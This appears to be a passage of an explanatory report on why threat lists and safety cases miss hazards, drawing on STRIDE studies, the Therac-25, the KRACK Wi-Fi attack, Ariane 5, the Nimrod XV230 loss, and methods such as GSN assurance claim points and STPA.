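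The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the drawing and matching steps as easy, and the search for threats as of normal difficulty. The researchers found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. They thought the teams were overwhelmed by the number of threats to consider, especially for denial of service, where the catalogue had 20 entries.

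The participants were students, and professionals might do better. The experts also used the catalogue to decide which threats counted, so a threat missing from the catalogue could not count as overlooked. If a team had thought of a real threat that the catalogue lacked, the marking rules would have counted it as incorrect. The 64% therefore measures how much people miss of what the method could have led them to find, and does not include any of the five kinds of omission that come from the method itself.

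### Threats removed by an assumption

A full STRIDE analysis produces more threats than most teams can handle. The diagrams in the newspaper study had 14 parts on average, and the experts calculated that an exhaustive analysis would give 214 threats. Analysts have to cut the number down, and one way is to make assumptions.

In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) examined 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made 5. Most of the assumptions were used to exclude threats (58% of the students' and 74% of the experts'). Most of the others explained why a threat was relevant or how urgent it was.

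An analyst who writes "encryption keys are stored safely" removes from the threat list every attack that begins with a stolen key. If the assumption turns out to be false, someone should reconsider all of those attacks, but few of the models would have made this easy. In about 70% of their assumptions, the students stated a condition without explaining how it affected the list, as did the experts in 58% of theirs.

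Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, but 23 of the 91 students and one of the five experts had made at least one such assumption. One was that an attacker would have no use for reports on whether a document had arrived. But the reports reveal who received the document and who had read it, which is the kind of information disclosure the students were looking for.

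The participants had only two and a half hours, which may have encouraged them to exclude more than they otherwise would. On the other hand, the researchers could count only the assumptions that people wrote down.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it used a far stronger electron beam and placed a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without them, the patient received a massive overdose. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada, and several of them died of their injuries.

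An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that prevented the beam from coming on in a dangerous configuration. AECL left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software to do the same job (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis in the form of a fault tree. It wrote down its assumptions, stating that testing had reduced programming errors and that any remaining software errors "are not included in the analysis". It also attributed errors by the computer to faulty hardware or random interference. The tree had a box for the computer selecting the wrong mode, to which AECL assigned a probability of 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number. Judging by the assumptions, it covered only the hardware.

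The software did contain errors. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to electrons. She finished within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets, so the software did not register the change, and the beam came on in a dangerous configuration. In another accident, in Yakima, Washington, a counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and a zero made the program skip a check on the position of the equipment in the beam's path.

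The analysts of 1983 could not fairly have been expected to predict either error, but a single box for "software turns on the strong beam with no target in place" would have been enough to raise the question of what else would protect the patient, and there was very little. The Therac-20 also had the software error behind the Tyler accidents, but its separate hardware prevented the error from hurting anyone.

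The assumption also affected the response to the first injuries. When a patient received an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault and suspected a small switch that indicated the equipment's position. It redesigned that part and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The accidents in Texas happened the following spring.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on one cause, and they list several in this case, including poor software engineering and slow reporting of incidents. AECL's document appeared to cover the machine but excluded the software, which had taken over much of the safety work, though this exclusion did not cause the overdoses.

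### Choosing what to overlook

Analysts who cannot cover every threat may do better to choose which ones they leave out. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of choosing at an automotive company. One team used STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. The other used a variant called eSTRIDE, first deciding which assets mattered most and then looking only for threats to those. Both teams spent up to six hours analyzing an app that lets drivers and technicians update a vehicle's software.

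The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack would work. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Both teams found correct threats at a similar rate. But the study had only seven people, three in one team and four in the other, so the differences could easily be due to who was in which team.

Under eSTRIDE's rules, analysts also skip threats to any part of the system that they assume existing security mechanisms protect. This saves a lot of time, but it makes excluding threats based on assumptions a normal step in the procedure, so the results depend on how well the team knows those mechanisms.

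In a larger experiment, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each part of the diagram or to each interaction between parts. The researchers found no significant difference in how fast the students found correct threats or in what share of their answers was correct, but they also could not show that the two variants were equivalent. Neither measure counts overlooked threats, for which the original experiment had found a significant difference. There is still little evidence about which procedure misses the fewest threats.

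### Threat lists from language models

Language models might help reduce oversights because they don't tire as a list of threats grows, but researchers have so far mostly tested them on narrower tasks, such as classifying threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that the best of five models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories with 72% accuracy. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced.

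In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 8 models, some with extra training in telecommunications or security, in 52 configurations on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers concluded that the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. A model that puts a known threat in the wrong category may lead someone to choose the wrong countermeasure. Its score on this task does not show whether it would have identified the threat on its own.

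Measuring that requires a list to compare with, usually one from an expert. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) criticises this reliance on human baselines, and its title suggests using applications with known weaknesses instead. A researcher can then check whether the model finds those weaknesses. This is a better test than agreement with an expert who may have missed the same things, but it covers only weaknesses that somebody knows about.

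The same paper describes a tool called ThreMoLIA, in which a language model draws on stored threat frameworks, design documents and earlier threat models. This should help catch threats that an analyst would have forgotten. But if the earlier threat models all left out a threat, they may lead the language model to leave it out too.

### The case for listing threats

Threat lists are still useful because a listed threat is concrete enough for an engineer to act on. "Someone could replace the sensor's message" leads fairly directly to encryption or a second sensor, whereas an engineer told only that "the crossing is secure" has no specific task to work on.

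The students' lists in the newspaper study missed more than two thirds of the known threats, but they still seem to have led to better security requirements. In the third year, four teams wrote requirements both before and after they used STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected how users would prove their identity, even though the researchers had asked for that. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, login sessions that expire, monitoring for password guessing, and second layers of protection in case the first failed. Scandariato and colleagues are cautious about such a small comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at the system a second time.

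People can also test a listed threat. Engineers at the crossing can disconnect the sensor at a quiet time to see whether the barriers come down, or jam the radio link and time how long the signaller takes to react. The result may show that the threat is less serious than they thought, or that the safeguard listed next to it does not work.

Lists also improve with experience. After someone parks a lorry on the rails at one crossing, the railway can add this threat to the list for every crossing in the country, and people who have never heard of the incident will check for it. The catalogue that the students used came from this kind of experience. But experience helps only if investigators identify the right cause. AECL learned about a switch from the accident in Hamilton, but patients in Texas were still exposed to the software errors.

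Accident records can help even when nobody knows what is missing from the list. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Because the 1 in 300 rate includes dams that failed for reasons nobody had listed, it would have given the Teton engineers a reason for doubt even after they had dealt with every problem they knew about.

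## How safety claims are listed, and what the lists leave out

Engineers list safety claims by starting from the conclusion they want to reach and asking what must be true for it to hold. They then ask the same question about each answer until they reach claims they can support with evidence.

### Working down from the top claim

At the level crossing, the top claim is that no train hits a vehicle. One of the three claims under it is that the barriers are down before any train arrives. The engineers then write that either the automatic system lowers the barriers or the signaller lowers them by hand.

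For the automatic system to work, the sensor has to register every train, its message has to reach the controller, the controller has to start the barriers early enough, and the motors have to turn. Engineers can leave the claim "the sensor registers every train" undivided, because they can check it by comparing a month of sensor records with the signalling log. For the signaller to lower the barriers instead, the camera has to show the whole crossing, somebody has to be at the desk, the button has to work, and again the motors have to turn.

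Rushby describes the ready-made blocks that CAE users work with, which include splitting a claim by component, property, environment or configuration. To split "the motors turn" by environment, an engineer might write separate claims for frost, heat and flooding. Each kind of split has a condition attached, in this case that no other weather at the crossing could stop a motor. GSN users have patterns, which are outlines for whole arguments, with questions to consider before using them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that very few reports exist of anyone reusing these patterns, especially between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experience.

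Some claims make sense only if others are true. Rushby's example is the statement that x divided by y is greater than 3, which means nothing if y is zero. Similarly, "no vehicle is between the barriers when they finish coming down" means little if the barriers never come down. Rushby suggests that engineers read each claim assuming only the claims that come earlier in the same step, because if they assumed all the others, two claims might support each other in a circle.

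A list may also contain claims that are not strictly necessary for the conclusion. For example, the aviation software guidelines DO-178C require developers to show that the software's requirements are verifiable. Verifiable requirements can still be wrong, but nobody could trust a check of the requirements if they were too vague to verify. Rushby calls claims of this kind confidence claims because they strengthen the support for the other claims.

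### Conditions that several safeguards share

Suppose the sensor, the controller, the camera and the motors all get their power from one cabinet beside the track. The engineers will then write "the cabinet has power whenever a train is due" twice, once under the automatic system and once under the signaller. The signaller is meant to be the backup, but a single blown fuse would disable both.

A failure modes and effects analysis could easily miss this. In the row for a sensor without power, the analyst would name the signaller's camera as the safeguard, and in the row for a camera without power, the sensor. Each row looks acceptable on its own. An analyst who draws a fault tree can find the shared fuse, but only by tracing both failures back to it and recognising it as a common cause. Someone listing claims asks what each safeguard needs, so they should be more likely to notice a shared need,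 although this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

Assumption-based planning is a related method from policy planning. James Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Planners take an existing plan and write down what it assumes, for example by asking what the plan's writers must have believed for each action to make sense. They then pick out the "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Among these, they look for vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could make false while the plan is still in use.

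For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the planners identify a signpost, which is an event that would warn them that the assumption is failing. They also plan a shaping action to help keep the assumption true and a hedging action to prepare for its failure. At the crossing, one load-bearing assumption is that the power stays on. A low-voltage alarm would be a signpost, regular cabinet maintenance would be a shaping action, and barriers heavy enough to fall under their own weight when the power fails would be a hedging action.

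Dewar's method does not require the assumptions to together prove that the plan will work, so planners can stop once they have found the important ones. A list of safety claims has to be enough for safety, which is harder to achieve, and it can fall short in at least four ways.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

Nobody can offer evidence for every claim, so the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lets authors assert a claim without evidence if its truth is self-evident to practitioners in the field. But people are unlikely to check a belief that every practitioner shares.

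Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such beliefs in software with unusually strong evidence of correctness. A distributed system is a group of computers that share work, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. The rules that keep the computers in agreement, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers chose three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that the code was correct.

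To produce such a proof, developers write a specification of what the system should do and a description of how the network and disk behave. A program called a verifier then checks that the code meets the specification. The proof does not cover the verifier itself or the shim layer, which is the code that connects the verified part to the actual network and disk.

The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, feeding the systems disordered network traffic and disk errors, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

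| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server expected to receive each request in one piece, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample program tested something that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | When part of the verifier crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from ordinary assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's developers assumed that a computer would finish writing an entry to disk before it crashed. Chapar's developers assumed that the network would neither lose nor duplicate messages, but they sent them in a way that allows both. Another bug was in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The proof treated memory as unlimited, but when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function ran out of memory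 and crashed the server.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, although they searched for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the study. For comparison, they read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and far more users. Even so, the results suggest that the proofs prevented the errors they covered, and that the remaining problems were mostly in the developers' assumptions.

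An assumption becomes testable once someone writes it down. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes and run the verifier on programs it should reject. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Since the researchers designed them after finding the bugs, we can't infer from this figure how many they would catch in a new system.

### True claims about the wrong property

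The other specification bug was that IronFleet's specification did not require servers to process each request only once. The servers did this anyway by recognising duplicates, but when the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch the feature off, the verifier still accepted the program. If a bank ran the altered program, a customer who withdrew £50 might lose £100. The developers agreed that the specification did not cover duplicates but disputed that this was a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include handling them. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

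A better-known case involves WPA2, the security protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake. Vanhoef's (2017) slides on *Key Reinstallation Attacks* list two results that predate the attack, a proof that the key stays secret and a proof that the encryption protocol is secure. But in 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to break the protection. Their attack, KRACK, doesn't require knowing the password or revealing the key.

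It takes advantage of the difference between agreeing on a key and installing it, meaning starting to use it:

1. The router and the phone exchange random numbers, and each combines them with a secret they already share to calculate the same key.
2. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation. It then encrypts each packet with the key and the current value of the counter, which goes up by one each time.
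3. An attacker positioned between the two blocks the fourth message. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero, so it begins to repeat combinations of key and counter that it has already used.

The repetition matters because the encryption turns each combination of key and counter into a stream of bits, S, and combines it with the message p to give the coded message c = p ⊕ S, where ⊕ flips the bits of p wherever S has a 1. If the phone sends two messages with the same stream, S cancels out:

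c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

The key was still secret, so the claim about the handshake was true. The encryption was also secure as long as the phone never used the same counter value twice with one key. The missing claim was that the phone installs each key only once, and the proof of the handshake did not model installation. Someone could have found the missing claim by asking how the encryption depended on the handshake, but each proof covered only its own part.

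The first repairs had the same weakness. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only an informal argument that they would work, and the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the official countermeasure in *Release the Kraken*. One method used a power-saving mode that appeared unrelated to security.

In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first model detailed enough to include the KRACK attacks. Earlier models had usually assumed perfect encryption, whereas this one let an attacker exploit a repeated counter value. Without the countermeasures, the model reproduced the attacks, which is good evidence that it covered the right property. With certain later countermeasures included, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret. Their proof applies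 only to what is in the model, and the Wi-Fi standard is more than 3,000 pages long.

### Weak steps from the claims to the conclusion

Some inference gaps are mistakes in the argument itself. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for flawed reasoning in three safety cases, chosen from eight that were publicly available. One was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, and another was a preliminary study for managing European airspace as a whole. The third was for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, which had to remain safe for ten million years. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies.

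| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the aircraft case, 16 of the 29 fallacies were reasons that did not support the claim above them. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Of the four supporting statements, only one was about validity. The other three were that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training is any good.

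The whole-airspace study contained a more dangerous kind of error. It argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander involved a similar interaction between parts that each worked.

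The totals make the aircraft case look worse than it was, because all but one of those 16 fallacies came from a single repeated pattern of reasoning. The repetition also explains some of the disagreement, since reviewer A stopped marking the pattern after the first few times. But each reviewer found two cases of ambiguous or misleading language in the same document, and they were not the same two. A third reviewer would probably have found more. The researchers judged only the reasoning, and an aircraft or a waste store can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

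Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, drawing on five general lists by philosophers and logicians. One is arguing from ignorance, and their example is a completeness claim, in which an author writes that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. They accept such a claim if the author can point to a sufficiently exhaustive search that found no others, so the quality of the search has to be part of the argument.

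### Claims that stop being true

A claim may have good evidence when someone writes it and become false later. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, in June 1996, because its guidance software relied on a claim about the older Ariane 4. Engineers had reused the Ariane 4 software, which converted a measure of the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. The original engineers had left out a check for larger values because Ariane 4 could not reach them. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster. The number became too large, and the backup guidance unit shut down. The main unit, which ran the same software, failed in the same way a fraction of a second later.

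The claim was correct for Ariane 4 but false when engineers applied it to a different rocket, even though the software had not changed. The accident also shows why shared conditions matter, because the backup would have protected the rocket against a broken unit but not against an error present in both units.

Other claims become false simply because time passes. The safety case for the Swiss waste store relies on the assumption that anyone who might dig into the site would have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could avoid this assumption, but it has to hold for a very long time.

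The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends updating an assurance case whenever the design, the use, the context or people's knowledge of the system changes. This is sensible, but it works only if someone connects the change to the claim it affects. The Ariane 5 engineers knew their rocket would follow a different flight path from Ariane 4's. Something like Dewar's signposts could have helped them, such as a note beside the claim about Ariane 4 that anyone who changed the flight path should recheck the claim.

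### Leveson's objection

So far, the omissions could all be honest mistakes by people who wanted to find the truth. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases also push their authors towards a particular answer. Her argument has four premises:

1. People who set out to show something tend to look for evidence in its favour and to read unclear evidence as support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
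2. A safety case requires its authors to show that the system is safe.
3. The authors are therefore likely to overlook or play down evidence that it is dangerous.
4. The designers have already tried to make the system safe and have convinced themselves that it is. Another person with the same aim adds little, whereas someone who tries to show that the system is dangerous may examine things the designers did not.

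She concluded that safety analysts should try to show that a system is dangerous, and should regard it as safe only to the extent that they fail.

Safety-case specialists mostly accept the first premise. Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias credible, and Rushby treats it as one of the two main problems in evaluating assurance cases, along with handling acknowledged doubts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes one way the bias can arise. Early in a project, authors often write down claims they hope to support later, then plan tests to produce the evidence. Unless someone reviews those plans critically, the authors may choose only tests the system is likely to pass.

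The second premise is true of the people who write a safety case, but not necessarily of everyone who works on it. A regulator's reviewer, for example, can have the job of finding faults in it.

There is less direct evidence for the third premise. Greenwell and colleagues found arguments that lacked evidence or gave irrelevant reasons. We would expect biased authors to make these mistakes, but busy or careless authors might make them too. The researchers left wishful thinking off their list of fallacies, since nobody is likely to write in a safety case that a claim is true because they want it to be. A reviewer who checks the reasoning may therefore find errors but be unable to tell whether bias caused them.

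The fourth premise seems the strongest, because it would have some force even if the authors were unbiased. Two people who ask the same question of the same documents will tend to get the same answer. But trying to show that a system is dangerous is not enough by itself. The students who applied STRIDE to the newspaper system were looking only for threats, and they still missed most of them.

### Nimrod XV230

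People who support Leveson's argument most often cite the accident to XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a bay beside one of the tanks, and a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines probably ignited it.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the aircraft with a team at the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review of the accident, concluded in his 2009 report that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

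This closely fits Leveson's first three premises. The authors believed the conclusion before they began, and they had been given the task of documenting it.

However, the Nimrod work also included a long hazard log, which had an entry for a fire in the bay where the fire later started. The analysts had rated such a fire improbable. According to Haddon-Cave's review, BAE Systems finished its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. The company nevertheless gave its customer the impression that the job was complete.

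The practice of arguing for safety was therefore not solely to blame. The search for hazards had found the right place to look, but the analysts then claimed, without good evidence, that a fire there was improbable. People then accepted the conclusion that the aircraft was safe even though a large share of the hazard log was unfinished. Anyone who compared the two could have seen that the conclusion did not follow from the log.

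Telling the same people to show that the Nimrod was dangerous might have helped, because they would have had a reason to look into how often fuel leaked and how hot the pipe became. But people who think a task is a formality can also list dangers carelessly. Haddon-Cave blamed much more than the safety case, including years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, so this one accident is not enough to show which method is better.

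### Replies from safety-case advocates

Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where GSN was developed, so they might be expected to defend safety cases. They reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only produce a safety case at the end of development. Early research at York and Adelard recommended starting the safety case alongside the design and maintaining it for the life of the system. This is a good reply to criticism of the method, but a weaker one to criticism of how people use it. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft first flew, and Habli and colleagues admit that practice rarely resembles the tidy version in research papers.

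Habli and colleagues also concede that the evidence for safety cases is poor. A 2017 review by Rinehart collected seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they improve the allocation of responsibility. The review relied entirely on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. Habli and colleagues consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

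But critics have the same problem, because hardly anyone has measured whether other safety methods work either. Habli and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and under what circumstances. One alternative is a detailed standard that specifies exactly what engineers in a particular industry should do. A company that spends less on its safety case could use the savings to follow such a standard or do more testing.

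The ideal experiment to answer the question would have two teams prepare the same system for approval, one with a safety case and one without, but few managers would pay for the work twice. Habli and colleagues propose observing real projects and comparing several explanations of what safety cases do, including some unfavourable to safety cases. One possible explanation is that writing the argument by hand makes engineers understand their system better. If most of the benefit comes from this, software that writes the argument for them could remove it.

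Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by thinking about what was dangerous.

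## How an assurance case joins hazards to claims

The main argument of a safety case is usually that a system is safe because engineers have controlled each hazard on a list. The list comes from a threat search, and each item on it becomes a claim that needs evidence.

### The hazard avoidance pattern

Tim Kelly of the University of York called this argument hazard avoidance when he catalogued reusable patterns of safety argument in the 1990s. The control-system diagram that Rushby reproduces has the same structure. For the level crossing, the top goal would be that the crossing is acceptably safe, and a context element would point to the hazard list and the analysis that produced it. Each hazard would then have its own goal that the engineers have eliminated it or made it unlikely enough.

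"Unlikely enough" needs a number or a rule. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* limits the probability of one hazard in a similar control system to one in a million per year, and that of another to one in a thousand per year. A second branch of the argument is about how carefully the developers wrote the software. Careful work could prevent some errors that nobody listed, but the required level of care depends on the listed hazards, so this branch also depends on the list.

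Kelly and McDermid also describe a more detailed pattern for the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Engineers sort the hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible risks. They must eliminate each intolerable risk or reduce it to a lower level. For a tolerable risk, they must show that the hazard comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures against it, and that reducing it further would cost disproportionately more.

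Under the pattern, the author can cite a hazard log that has never contained an intolerable risk as evidence that the system has none. A careless search makes this claim easier to support, because a team that finds fewer hazards has fewer to explain. Kelly and McDermid warn about three pitfalls, including definitions that leave some levels of risk uncovered, but they do not mention hazards missing from the log.

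The argument can fail even when the list is complete. Fifty hazards, each with a probability of one in a million, could have a combined probability of one in 20,000, which may be too high. Hazards can also interact. Another of Kelly and McDermid's patterns, used to argue that each function of a system is safe, requires a further claim that the functions do not interact or that their interactions are harmless. Someone who argues hazard by hazard has to remember to add a similar claim.

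### Evidence that the list is complete

The whole argument depends on the claim that the threat list is complete. In an assurance case, this is one claim among many, and the main evidence for it is the list itself, together with the record of how the team produced it. *Safety Case Development* (Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, 1995) already treated the completeness of safety analyses as a key issue in industrial practice.

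Engineers can offer four kinds of evidence that a list of hazards is complete. One is the method they used to compile it. If the team used HAZOP, a reviewer can check that it applied every guide word to every part of the design. But a team could do this perfectly for the crossing at Hixon and still miss the hazard posed by the transporter, because the crossing worked as its designers intended.

A hazard search is also more convincing if the team was competent, with, for example, a signaller, a maintenance engineer and someone who drives heavy lorries. Experience has limits, though, as the mechanics showed when they looked at a fault tree with half its branches missing.

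Independent review can provide a rough number. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, a second team working separately finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 16 of the first team's 20 hazards, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the hazards, there are 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 in total. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ items with m in common,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

The two teams found 28 different hazards between them, so about two remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams worked from a map that left out the farm track, neither would find it, and the estimate would be too low.

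Incident records can put an upper limit on the risk from unlisted hazards. Suppose a railway wrote its hazard list 20 years ago, has run 1,500 similar crossings since then, and has traced every collision to a hazard on the original list. That is 30,000 crossing-years without a collision from an unlisted hazard. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n, which here is 1 in 10,000 per crossing per year.

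The calculation has to use the original list, because railways add unexpected causes to their lists after accidents. Even then, the limit is 100 times higher than the one-in-a-million target in Kelly and McDermid's example. The railway would need about 2,000 years of records to reach that target. The calculation also doesn't help with a new design or an attacker who has only recently become interested in level crossings.

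All this evidence is about the search or the past, so it can be accurate even if the list is missing a hazard. The exception is a list that is complete by logic, such as one that says a barrier is either fully down or not fully down. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, similarly divide an insulin pump's doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. But they point out that some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the definition may leave it unclear whether a dose commanded by an attacker counts as commanded. Even when a list is logically complete, someone still has to check that its definitions put every dose in the right category.

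### Separating safety from confidence

A diagram that includes the hazards, the controls, the team's qualifications and the test procedures soon becomes hard to follow. Hawkins, Kelly and their co-authors proposed splitting its contents into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, such as "the barriers fall when the power fails". The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, so it includes claims about how people carried out the tests and searches.

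A small black rectangle on a GSN arrow, called an assurance claim point, marks each place where the safety argument needs support from the confidence argument. At the crossing, these points would raise different questions:

- On the arrow from the top goal to the hazards, does controlling each hazard make the crossing safe?
- On the arrow to the hazard list, is this the right list for this crossing, and is it free of mistakes?
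- On the arrow from a goal to its evidence, does the test support the goal, and did the testers follow the procedure?

The claim that the hazard list is complete belongs on the arrow leading to it. The paper's first GSN diagram uses an oval for the assumption that engineers have identified the hazards completely and correctly. In later diagrams, a rectangle on this arrow replaces the oval and shows that the author must support the claim with an argument.

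Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an assurance deficit. For each assertion, the confidence argument must include grounds for believing it, evidence that the deficits have been identified, and reasons why the remaining ones are tolerable.

Suppose nobody knows whether any private tracks join the road near the rails. The engineers record this gap as a deficit. They could gather more evidence by walking the route, change the design by fencing both sides of the road, limit how the crossing operates, or add an independent line of argument. If they decide to leave the gap, they should consider how likely a search would be to find a track and how much of the safety argument would fail if it did. The gap deserves more effort when either is greater.

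A confidence argument is clearly better than an unsupported assumption, because the reader can see what the engineers don't know. But it includes the claim that its author has identified the gaps in that knowledge, which is another completeness claim. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no one can close every gap and that someone has to judge when to stop.

Some of the supporting reasons in the paper's own example are weak. One deficit is that a patient might alter the insulin pump, so the design documents would no longer describe it. The paper argues that this deficit is tolerable partly because there are no reports of patients doing so. Unless someone has looked for such cases, this is an argument from ignorance, which Greenwell and colleagues list as a fallacy. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that the pump's own checks would probably detect the change and raise an alarm.

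Separate arguments are also inconvenient, because a reader has to move between them. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, prefer to attach the reasons for confidence to each step of the main argument, with links to a separate confidence case if anyone wants one. They tried this on a research safety case of more than 600 elements for a drug infusion pump. They found 127 credible reasons for doubt and addressed some of them by changing the argument, adding support, or both. The case was an unfinished draft with few explanations of its reasoning, so a finished one should have fewer problems. Still, looking for reasons to doubt each step led them to correct the main argument, which they might not have done if they had only added a statement of confidence at the end.

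### Turning hazards into claims with STPA

STPA includes a step that turns threats into claims. The team rewrites each unsafe control action as a constraint, such as "the controller never raises the barriers while a train is approaching", which engineers can then test as a claim.

Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, build a whole safety case in this way, with a level of claims for each type of STPA result. They demonstrate it on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. For the crossing, the levels might be:

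| STPA result | Claim in the safety case | What the claim assumes about the list |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: a death or injury | The crossing poses no unacceptable risk of death or injury | The team has named every relevant loss |
| Hazard: a vehicle on the rails when a train arrives | The design keeps this hazard under control | No other state of the crossing leads to the loss |
| Command: raise the barriers | The team has examined when this command is unsafe | The control structure includes every command |
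| Unsafe command: the controller raises the barriers while a train is approaching | The controller never does this | The team has considered every relevant situation |
| Scenario: the signaller's button cancels the automatic command | The button cannot cancel the command | The team has found every way the unsafe command could happen |
| Countermeasure: new software ignores the button while the barriers are falling | The new software works | No further list is involved |

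The last column shows the completeness claim split into five smaller ones. These are easier to review, since a railway manager may be able to name a missing loss without understanding the software. Ahlbrecht and colleagues attach a justification to each assumption, such as a rigorous review of how the team identified the losses. They also give commands their own level so that a reviewer would notice if the team had forgotten to analyse one.

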